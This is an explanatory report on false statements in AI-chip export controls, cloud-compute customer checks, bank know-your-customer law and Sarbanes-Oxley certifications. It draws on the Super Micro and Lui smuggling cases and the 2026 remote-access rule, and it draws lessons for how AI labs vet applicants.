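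Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and most news reports use this figure for the whole scheme. The department values the diverted servers only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth were diverted.

The manufacturer's compliance staff, whose job was to stop illegal exports, received documents and messages that named Company-1 as the end user. As the orders grew, the staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

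Prosecutors say that before an audit in August 2025, the defendants filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already gone to China. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025 for an inspection by the Commerce Department. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attaching them to the dummies, and packing the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, Sun answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

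An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers is checking one set of statements against another, and the same people can falsify both. Switching on a few machines chosen at random would presumably have exposed the replica machines. AI labs have a similar problem if they check an applicant's consultancy by looking at a website the applicant built.

Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has argued that the company was deceived, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. The company said it had a "robust compliance programme", which The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* treats with some scorn. But if the allegations are true, the programme did detect the problem, and senior people with an interest in the sales got around it. A lab could face the same conflict between the staff who vet customers and the staff who sell to them.

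The export regulations, unlike the gun statute, still work when an insider at the seller is corrupt, because the lie must reach the government but need not deceive the seller. A buyer could not defend himself by showing that the manufacturer's co-founder knew the truth.

The three defendants are now in different positions. Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters report based on the court docket. He admitted four counts, which *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the three announced in March.

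EconoTimes reports that the plea agreement, which it dates to November, obliges Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors want it. Sun is under home detention in New York, and a judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board. Liaw is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, and prosecutors say he is living in Taiwan. Sun may testify before a jury, but his guilty plea proves nothing against Liaw.

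### The indictment of Greg Lui

On 1 October 2026, a week before Sun's plea, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a small technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes the chips in them as commonly used for "Super Intelligence (SI)" applications. US government documents from late 2026 use that term in place of "AI", following Executive Order 14434.

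The alleged method relied on false documents rather than replicas. Earthmade bought the servers from American manufacturers, giving them documents that named permitted end users in countries that required no licence. It shipped the servers to places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where someone sent them on to China. Two companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026), from the local news site MyNewsLA.

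Prosecutors say that in January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged with a partner to send them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. According to the packing list, the servers contained chips that could not go to China without a licence. Two months later, prosecutors say, a co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China.

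Lui, who has not been tried, faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted of conspiring to violate export controls, up to 20 for conspiring to launder money and up to 10 for smuggling (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*).

Unlike a foreign buyer who deceives an American exporter, Lui was an American customer who, according to prosecutors, bought the servers inside the country and then arranged their export. The manufacturers may never have filed anything with the government about where the servers were going, in which case they would not have passed his statements on to an agency. Any false filing for the shipment would have been a separate lie by him or his agent.

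### Why prosecutors charge the export

The two big cases contain seven different charges, counting the one that Sun's plea added:

- Four concern the export itself. Each case has a conspiracy to violate export controls and a smuggling charge.
- Two concern deceit, and both are in the Super Micro case. One is conspiracy to defraud the United States, which in American law includes obstructing an agency's work by dishonest means. The other is Sun's conspiracy to obstruct justice.
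- One concerns money, the laundering charge against Lui.

None of them is the specific offence of making a false export filing. The groups overlap a little, because a conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act can include a plan to make false statements. But in describing these counts, the Justice Department stresses the diversion of servers to China without a licence and presents the lies mostly as the way the defendants concealed it.

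The U.S. Department of Justice showed the same preference in a Houston case. Its criminal complaint charged Fanyue Gong with conspiring to smuggle, although the BIS agent whose affidavit supported the complaint listed false export documents among the offences he investigates.

The penalties explain part of this. A false filing carries at most five years in prison, while conspiring to violate the Act carries up to 20. The lies are also more useful to prosecutors as evidence than as charges. To convict someone of an export crime, prosecutors must show that he acted willfully, and an exporter who sends goods to the wrong country can say he misunderstood a complicated rule. That is harder to argue if he signed a false certificate, and harder still if a camera filmed him sticking serial numbers on an empty case. Without the declaration, prosecutors would have fewer lies to show a jury.

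This differs from gun cases, where lying on the form was often the easiest offense to charge. A straw buyer's later conduct may be hard to trace, but the sale of a $280,000 server leaves invoices, bank transfers and shipping records. An AI user who lies to a lab is probably more like the gun buyer, because he pays little, receives nothing physical, and may leave no record of his purpose except his application.

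These cases offer little evidence that the authorities treat the lie as a reason to step in early. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, but he was not arrested until 2026. English's alleged lies led to no exports, yet prosecutors filed their complaint more than two years after the first of them.

### Lies that worked

The FBI counts refused gun purchases, so researchers can see how few lead to a charge. Nobody has a similar figure for false end-use statements, because a successful one leaves only a record of what looks like an ordinary sale to a company in Southeast Asia.

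The prosecutions give a rough minimum. At the prices in English's and Lui's orders, roughly $230,000 to $280,000 a server, Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought 9,000 to 11,000 servers. The true number may be lower, since servers with newer chips cost more and prosecutors have not said that every server went to China. Lui's alleged $300 million would add about a thousand more. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes.

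EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions over Nvidia equipment. Some of the alleged lies were crude. In a Tampa case, the company that bought the chips was called Janford Realtor, and prosecutors said it had never completed a property deal. A seller might have stopped the purchase by asking why an estate agent needed AI chips. In Houston, prosecutors say, warehouse workers removed Nvidia's markings and applied labels for a nonexistent brand called SANDKYAN, though the relabeling would have deceived only people who looked at the boxes.

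These are only the schemes that investigators found, so careless ones are probably overrepresented. Inspection also seems to have come late in the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department visited in December 2025, after Company-1 had been buying for at least a year and months after the largest diversions that prosecutors have specified.

Because BIS can see so little from Washington, it depends heavily on companies to report their own violations. It treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as an aggravating one. Disclosure counts in a company's favor only if the company comes forward before the government has learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an inquiry. This policy partly addresses Arlen's worry about companies that monitor themselves, though BIS can still refer a disclosing company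 to the Justice Department.

The Commerce Department has also moved to close the route through third countries. On 16 November 2026 it announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, EconoTimes reports. Before this, a false end-use statement kept the sale away from BIS. Now the exporter has to apply, so officials see the buyer's claims before the servers leave and can refuse the licence. Smugglers will have an incentive to invent an American headquarters or use a country that is not on the list, though a claim about headquarters is at least easier to check than a claim about what will later happen to a server.

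### Certifying H200 exports to China

The government has meanwhile made some direct exports to China easier, in return for more declarations. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications to export Nvidia H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences to re-export these chips from a third country to China, or to sell them to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

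To qualify, the exporter must certify facts about its own business and the buyer, including how many of the chips it has sold in the United States. It must show that the exports will not delay American customers' orders, and that the computing power sent to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers for the same product. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, describe the buyer's physical security, and obtain an account of how the buyer checks its own customers. Finally, it must list any intended remote users (those who would rent the chips over the internet) who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries, or whose parent companies are there.

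An independent laboratory then has to test chips from every shipment before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample from each batch. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time, and exporters who use it must then find another before they can benefit from the new policy.

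Laboratory testing is the part of the scheme that depends least on trust, because someone other than the exporter measures the chips. But the laboratory only confirms that the chips perform as described in the application. Prosecutors in the smuggling cases accuse the defendants of lying about where servers were going, which testing the chips cannot reveal.

BIS says it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It can compare sales figures with a company's accounts, and it has the laboratory's results. Checking the list of remote users would require the records of a data centre in China. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That estimate covers filling in forms and probably leaves out the enquiries behind them, but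 it gives no indication that officials expected much new investigation.

The hardest certification concerns future conduct. If the Chinese buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights (the learned numbers in a trained AI model) to undisclosed users without permission from BIS. It must also verify that they will not give military users, among others, remote access to what they train on the chips. The exporter may do this "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary", which in practice means asking the buyer.

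An exporter cannot know what a data centre in Shanghai will do months later. If the data centre makes a sincere promise and later breaks it, the exporter did not lie when it signed the certificate. To convict the exporter, prosecutors would have to show that it never asked, or that it knew the promise was worthless. In effect, the exporter certifies that it was given the promise and had no reason to doubt it, although the certificate's wording is much broader.

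The buyer is the party that can really lie about its plans, because it knows them. Section 764.2(g) covers the buyer's promise because it reaches BIS through the exporter. But the buyer's managers are in China, where American prosecutors cannot arrest them, so the realistic penalty is to cut the company off from further chips. That may help deter a buyer that needs new ones every year or two.

The duty to report changes fills part of the gap. An exporter that learns its customer has passed on model weights must tell BIS, even if its original certificate was honest. But none of the certifications requires the exporter to check on the customer later, and an exporter that never checks is unlikely to learn anything it has to report. Diverted weights are also easier to hide than diverted servers. Someone has to build replicas to conceal that servers are missing, whereas a customer can pass on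 a copy of the weights and keep the original.

BIS could deal with this more directly by making the buyer's promise a condition of the licence. The regulations already forbid anyone to act contrary to a licence's terms, so a breach would be a violation regardless of what the exporter believed when it applied. AI labs face a similar choice when a company asks to use a restricted model on behalf of its clients. The company cannot honestly certify that no client will misuse the model, but it can promise to check its clients and report any misuse it finds, and the lab could hold it to both promises.

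## Customer checks at banks and at cloud providers

Banking has two kinds of rules that a government could apply to AI labs. A customer who lies to get a loan commits a federal crime, and a bank that fails to identify its customers can face penalties in the billions. Researchers and officials who want to control rented computing power have borrowed from both. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may be able to rent them in another country, and the business renting them out then knows about as much about the company as a bank knows about a new account holder.

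### Lying to get a loan

Section 1014 of Title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement to influence a lender's decision on a loan or similar transaction. It protects every federally insured bank, among other lenders. Congress raised the maximum sentence from two years to 20 in 1989, in response to the collapse of hundreds of savings institutions, and to 30 in 1990. Prosecutors do not have to show that the bank believed the lie or lost money.

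Prosecutors also do not have to show that the lie was material. Jerry Wells and Kenneth Steele ran a company that leased photocopiers and sold its rights under the leases to banks. Prosecutors accused them of hiding some of the lease terms from the banks and forging their wives' signatures on personal guarantees. A jury convicted both men, but an appeals court threw out the convictions because the judge, not the jury, had decided that the lies were material. In *United States v. Wells* (1997), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove materiality, because section 1014 does not mention it.

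Justice David Souter, writing for eight of the nine justices, thought the statute's other words would exclude trivial lies. The speaker must intend to influence the bank, and few people try to do that with a lie about something that doesn't matter to the bank. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, doubting that Congress had meant to make every minor lie told to please a loan officer a felony.

Section 1014 suits AI labs better than the gun statute does, because it covers lies told to meet standards that banks set themselves. No law forbids lending to a man with a modest income, but he commits the offence if he invents a higher salary to satisfy the bank's policy. Abramski's lie, by contrast, mattered only because federal law restricted the sale. An offence modelled on section 1014 could cover lies to a lab without Congress first deciding who may use which model. Congress would still need a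 reason to make the lab's private decisions a federal concern. For banks, the reason is that the government repays depositors when a bank fails.

### Misleading answers after *Thompson*

Patrick Daley Thompson, a Chicago politician, took three loans from a local bank: $110,000 in 2011, $20,000 in 2013 and $89,000 in 2014. The bank failed in 2017, and a company collecting its debts sent him a bill for about $269,000, including interest. In a recorded call, he disputed the figure and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000. He had borrowed that much in 2011 but left out the two later loans. A jury convicted him under section 1014, and he served four months in prison.

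In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that section 1014 does not cover a statement that is misleading but true. Chief Justice John Roberts gave the example of a tennis player who says she "won the championship" when her opponent forfeited. Her statement is true, though listeners may assume a match was played. Context helps determine what a statement means, and the Court sent the case back for the appeals court to consider whether a jury could have found Thompson's words false.

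Nobody on the call had asked Thompson for the total of all his loans. If someone had, "$110,000" would have been false. The same problem can arise with forms at banks, cloud providers and AI labs, where a loosely worded question lets someone mislead with a true answer.

| Loose question | True but misleading answer | Tighter question |
|---|---|---|
| How much did you borrow? | "$110,000", from a man who later borrowed $109,000 more | What is the total of every loan you have taken from this bank? |
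| Where is your company based? | "Singapore", from the subsidiary of a Beijing company | In which country does your ultimate parent company have its headquarters? |
| Will you use these chips for product recommendations? | "Yes", from a company that will also train a language model on them | What will you run on these chips, and what share of the computing time will each use take? |

The tighter questions take longer to answer and will lead to more honest mistakes. Section 1014 does not punish those mistakes, since it applies only to people who know their answer is false.

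Legislators can also solve the problem in the statute. The export regulations already forbid "false or misleading" statements, so a buyer who gave BIS a technically accurate but deceptive account of its plans could not rely on *Thompson*. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a representation is likewise false if it is untrue or misleading and the person making it knows that it is, or might be, although prosecutors must also prove dishonesty and an intention to gain or cause a loss.

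### What a bank has to find out

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and rules that followed the attacks of September 2001, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the person's identity through documents or other records. If the customer is a company, the bank generally has to identify someone who controls it and anyone who owns 25 percent or more. The bank must then watch the account and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury, usually within 30 days. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about a report and protects the bank from lawsuits for making one.

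A customer's answers are useful for monitoring even if nobody ever prosecutes a lie. If someone opens an account for a small restaurant and then deposits $400,000 in cash every week, the bank can see that the deposits don't fit the business the customer described. It can make this comparison because it processes every payment. A gun dealer gets no further information about a buyer after the sale, and an exporter gets little unless it investigates.

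Section 1014 is mainly about borrowing, so it may not cover a false name on an ordinary deposit account. Prosecutors can usually charge that kind of lie as bank fraud instead.

### The penalty on TD Bank

In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violate the Bank Secrecy Act, and agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and three regulators. It was the first American bank to plead guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy. According to the Justice Department, the bank's automated system failed to monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives had insisted that the monitoring budget stay flat from year to year, even as the bank's profits and risks grew.

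Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts between 2019 and 2023. The largest, which handled over $470 million, deposited large amounts of cash in accounts held in other people's names and gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. In another scheme, five employees helped open accounts and issue debit cards, which the network used to withdraw money in Colombia.

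Punishing only the customers would have done little about this. Some employees knew what was happening, and the bank had chosen not to pay for the systems that would have alerted the others. Prosecutors charged more than two dozen people involved in the schemes, but only the plea agreement and the regulators' orders gave TD a reason to spend more on monitoring. TD accepted an outside monitor for three years, and one regulator capped the size of its American retail business. The cap probably worries shareholders more than a one-time fine.

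Heavy penalties also make banks overcautious, because reporting too little may bring a penalty like TD's, while reporting too much only adds some staff costs. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. When the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018, the typical bank said that law enforcement had followed up on about 4 percent of its reports. This suggests that many reports lead nowhere, though the group wants lighter rules and a report with no follow-up may still be useful in a database. Banks also close the accounts of customers who look risky, and honest customers seldom learn why.

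AI labs that faced penalties like TD's would probably respond similarly, spending more on vetting and turning away more applicants from unfamiliar countries or small firms.

### Applying bank checks to computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI to identify their largest customers, as banks do. At the time, American cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips.

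The case for regulating rentals of computing power starts from the weakness of export controls on chips. Once a chip has left the country, the government cannot recall it or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A rental provides computing power only from moment to moment, and the provider knows how much each customer uses and can restrict it or shut it off.

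The scheme would apply above a threshold set in total computing operations. Providers already count chip-hours to bill customers and can convert these into operations. The government would adjust the threshold as training methods became more efficient. Providers would collect information about customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records, and report any customer that matched a profile the government considered high-risk. The Commerce Department could then order them to refuse particular customers.

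A cloud provider would not have to rely on the customer for one of the most important facts, the amount of computing power used. The provider can see this just as a bank sees how much money moves through an account, so nobody can hide a huge training run by describing it as a small one. The customer can still lie about who it is and what the computing is for, or divide a run among several providers, each of which sees a modest amount. Egan and Heim recognise this last risk and want providers to cooperate with each other and the government. They also ask for official guidance on how competing providers can do so without breaking antitrust law.

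The proposal does not cover developers that train models in their own data centres, where there is no provider to check them. Egan and Heim suggest that the scheme might eventually include large technology companies' internal use of computing power, but each company would then be both the customer and the gatekeeper. They also argue against a complete ban on cloud access for China, saying that American providers would lose business while Chinese companies built their own capacity or rented elsewhere.

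### The Commerce Department's draft of 2024

In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce published a draft rule, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), that adopted part of this idea. It would have required American cloud providers to have a written programme for identifying foreign customers. Before opening an account, a provider would have collected the customer's name, address, email, telephone number and means of payment, and the locations where the customer would use the service. It would also have logged the internet addresses from which the customer connected. The provider would have had to verify these details well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed.

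The draft followed banking practice on company ownership. A provider would have had to identify and verify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. Four allies holding 24 percent each could stay below the ownership threshold, but whoever directed them would still count as exercising control. American providers would also have had to ensure that foreign resellers of their cloud services had equivalent programmes.

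The checks did not apply to a customer if it and all its beneficial owners were American. A foreign customer could avoid them by falsely claiming to be American, so the draft required providers to use reasonable diligence in checking such claims. Providers also had to specify in their programmes when they would refuse, restrict, close or more closely monitor an account if they could not establish who the customer was.

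Section 7.308 would have required providers to report, generally within 15 days, when they knew that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. For enforcement, Section 7.309 relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a sanctions law under which a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison. The draft placed these duties on providers and resellers, as bank regulation places similar duties on banks. A customer who lied would mainly have risked losing the account, unless prosecutors could use another law.

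The draft depended on two executive orders. Donald Trump signed the first, on identifying foreign cloud customers, at the end of his first term. Joe Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023, and the training reports came from that order. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025. In March 2025, AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed, not enacted. In November 2026, the government restricted rented chips through export controls instead.

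### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, US export controls did not cover renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for an office elsewhere, as BIS explained in guidance dated 31 May 2026. A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced chips in Malaysia that it could not buy there without a licence.

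The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, drew attention to these arrangements, and officials were studying them by August 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the rentals as legal. Three months later the government closed much of the gap. BIS announced the new rule but attributed its drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says this was the first such BIS rule they had seen.

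The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, though the public can comment on it until January. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips with "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is. The Bureau decides each application case by case.

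The rule measures computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. A licence is required when the total TPP available to these companies exceeds 12 million, which takes about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. It takes only about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

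Leading developers train their models on many times that number, so the threshold should catch any serious attempt to build such a model quickly. But it measures how many chips a customer can use at once, while Egan and Heim's threshold would count total computation. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s for two years and accumulate a great deal of computing without ever exceeding the limit.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert for the law firm's clients, explains that the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", sites networked to share work and data as a unified whole. This makes it harder to split a purchase, but sites without such a link appear to count separately, so a company could still divide its purchase among several unconnected operators.

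The rule covers changes after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later starts supplying a large amount of computing power to a Chinese customer, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat gives the US government some power over foreign operators it may not be able to prosecute, because they will want the next generation of chips.

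### Knowledge and ownership

The licence requirement depends on knowledge, which the export regulations define to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of facts or deliberate avoidance of them, so an operator that declined to ask where its largest customer came from could not safely plead ignorance. The Prodigy ruling gave online services an incentive to look less closely, since doing so could reduce their liability. The export rules weaken that kind of incentive but do not remove it, because an operator that asks the expected questions and accepts weak answers is in a better legal position than one that investigates until it finds a problem.

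BIS also expects exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in Country Group D:5 or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. The licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, which a company can choose. A Chinese founder might move the head office to Singapore, lease space there and truthfully give that address on every form. Knowing who owns and controls the business helps an operator judge whether the Singapore office really runs it.

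A customer can also lie by hiding its Chinese parent behind a chain of shell companies. Company registers in many places do not show the real owners, and checks on individuals can fail if those individuals present false identities. Banks have struggled with shell companies for decades, even though they have more staff and experience than most data-centre operators.

### A false claim to run a recommender system

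The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption gives a Chinese customer a reason to misdescribe its work, since the chips that rank products for shoppers can also train a language model.

Suppose a company in Beijing runs a shopping app and rents 2,000 H200s from a Japanese operator. It signs a form stating that it will use all of them to recommend products. But it uses only 500 for that and trains a language model on the other 1,500, whose combined TPP of about 24 million is twice the threshold. Neither the operator nor the American company that supplied the servers applies for a licence, because both believe the exemption covers all 2,000 chips.

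The American exporter has probably done nothing wrong. If it shipped the servers before the Chinese company became a customer, it could not have known about the arrangement. If it shipped them to fill this order, BIS would ask whether it had seen warning signs, such as a request for expensive high-speed networking that a shopping app was unlikely to need.

The operator's legal position is less secure. Under the section, it needs a licence only if it knows of a use that requires one, so it has a good defence if it made reasonable enquiries and was told a convincing lie. That defence weakens the longer its own records contradict the customer's story. Once it learns the truth, it has to stop the training or obtain a licence.

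The customer told the lie, but the law applies to the customer least directly. The customer claimed, in effect, that nobody needed to apply for a licence, so the operator kept the form in its own files, and section 764.2(g) does not cover a lie that never reaches the government. The same gap appeared when Tommy Shad English's alleged certificates went only to the sellers, although that sale failed, while the customer's lie succeeds here. If BIS later questioned the operator and the operator repeated the claim, the false statement would reach the agency, perhaps a year after the training had ended.

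Prosecutors could also argue that the customer caused an unlicensed transfer by deceiving the operator. Federal law treats someone who willfully causes another person to commit a forbidden act as if they had done it themselves, even if the other person is innocent. No court has applied that argument to the new section. Even if it succeeded, the people responsible would probably be in Beijing, and the practical punishment would be to put the company on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties whose access to American goods it restricts.

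Most of the evidence would come from the cloud operator. Demand for shopping recommendations tends to be high in the evening and low in the early morning. A large training run keeps its chips working hard day and night for weeks, sends heavy traffic between them, and saves large files at regular intervals. The operator could notice these patterns without reading any of the customer's data. It could also compare the number of chips with the size of the app, since a shop with 50,000 users would be unlikely to need 2,000 H200s.

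None of these signs would be conclusive. Companies train recommender models as well as run them, sometimes with methods similar to those used for language models, so an honest customer could also produce weeks of steady load. The strongest evidence might be a finished model. A company that releases a large language model must have trained it somewhere, and investigators could compare the release date and the model's likely computing needs with the operator's records. They would then look for emails or project plans showing what the managers intended when they signed the form. If the managers had planned only to recommend products and changed their minds six months later, the original statement was true, and the case would depend on whether anyone had a duty to report the change.

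The form's wording would also matter. If it had asked only whether the customer would run a recommender system, the company could have truthfully answered yes. If it had required the company to list every use and report changes within a fixed time, the same conduct would have been a false statement or a broken promise. BIS could also require operators to send it the claims of customers who rely on the exemption. It already requires monthly reports from exporters who use the separate exception for American-headquartered companies in Malaysia and the four other countries that now need licences. If it required a similar report for recommender systems, the operator would pass the Beijing company's lie on to BIS, and section 764.2(g) would apply.

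## Company officers' certifications and lies to auditors

A company that lies on a form can escape punishment because no single person in it knew the whole truth. At the operator of the Beijing shopping app, for example, a sales manager might have signed the form in good faith, not knowing that the company's engineers were planning the language model. American securities law addresses this problem by making two named people at every public company answer for what it tells investors. It also forbids a company's managers to mislead its auditor, a private firm that the company hires to check its accounts. An outside evaluator that an AI lab pays to test its models is in much the same position as an auditor.

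### What the officers sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Two of its provisions require certificates from a company's chief executive and finance chief. Under Section 302, these officers personally vouch for each quarterly and annual report the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They also vouch for the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for catching errors and fraud before they reach the accounts. Section 906, now 18 U.S.C. 1350, requires a second certificate with reports that contain financial statements, and makes it a crime to sign one knowing that the report does not meet the section's requirements.

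| | Section 302 | 18 U.S.C. 1350 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officers certify | The report is accurate, and they have checked the internal controls | The report fully complies with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances |
| State of mind | Negligence can be enough | The officer must know that the report falls short |
| Who enforces it | The SEC, in civil cases | The Justice Department, in criminal cases |
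| Penalties for an officer | Fines, court orders and bans from running public companies | Up to 10 years and $1 million if knowing; up to 20 years and $5 million if willful |

The criminal offence, as worded in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, requires knowledge for both maximum penalties. The higher maximum applies when the officer also certified "willfully".

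In the criminal certificate, officers state that the report fairly presents the company's finances "in all material respects", but their statement that it fully complies with the reporting rules has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, an officer who knew of a trivial breach of those rules would commit a felony by signing. Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) doubted that courts would accept that reading, given the size of the penalties, or that prosecutors would try it.

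### What the signature changes

In a large company, a salesman may know that a customer never paid, while a clerk records the sale and the finance chief sees only the quarterly total. Without a certificate, the chief executive can say he relied on the people below him, and they can say the report was not theirs. The certificate makes the report the signing officer's own statement. It also makes it harder for him to claim that nobody told him, because he has vouched for the system that should have told him. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2020), the Act required chief executives and finance chiefs to become personally involved in how the company captures material information.

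The effect is stronger in civil cases, where the SEC can argue that an officer who signed without asking questions was negligent and that negligence alone violated the rule. A prosecutor using section 1350 has to prove that the officer knew the report was wrong. Naming a signatory therefore removes the defence that nobody knew, but the signatory can still claim that he did not know the report was wrong.

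Richard Scrushy, founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried in a criminal case of this kind. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty over the company's accounting fraud, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, and five former finance chiefs testified against him. An Alabama jury acquitted him on every count in June 2005.

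The verdict is weak evidence about the certification offence, which was only one of the 36 counts. John Coffee, a securities law professor, told the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) that a jury in a neutral city would have convicted quickly. The jurors in Birmingham also had to work through a 37-page verdict form. But lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* pointed out that, more generally, a certification charge depends almost entirely on whether the officer knew of the fraud. Once the jurors decided that Scrushy did not, they had no reason to convict him of false certification.

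The certificate gave prosecutors another charge, but not one that was easier to prove. A chief executive vouches for thousands of entries that other people made and can be mistaken about them, whereas a gun buyer knows whose money he is spending. A company officer who signs an application to an AI lab would be easier to hold to a narrow statement, such as "I have seen the client's written permission for this test", than to a general assurance that the company vets its clients.

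Scrushy settled the SEC's fraud claims for $81 million in 2007, and two years later a civil court, which needs less proof than a criminal jury, found him liable for $2.88 billion, according to JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009). His lawyers said he did not have the money.

### How often anyone enforces it

Prosecutors have rarely used the certification offence since. In 2006, Madigan found in *SOX* that only a handful of cases under the Act had reached court. *Threat of Jail Time Has Not Yet Been Used* (2012), a law firm's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, described the criminal penalty as still unused ten years after the Act. One reason it gave was that the government began to doubt it could persuade jurors that complicated financial conduct was criminal after a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns hedge-fund managers in 2009. No official tally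 of section 1350 charges appears to exist, so the total since then is uncertain.

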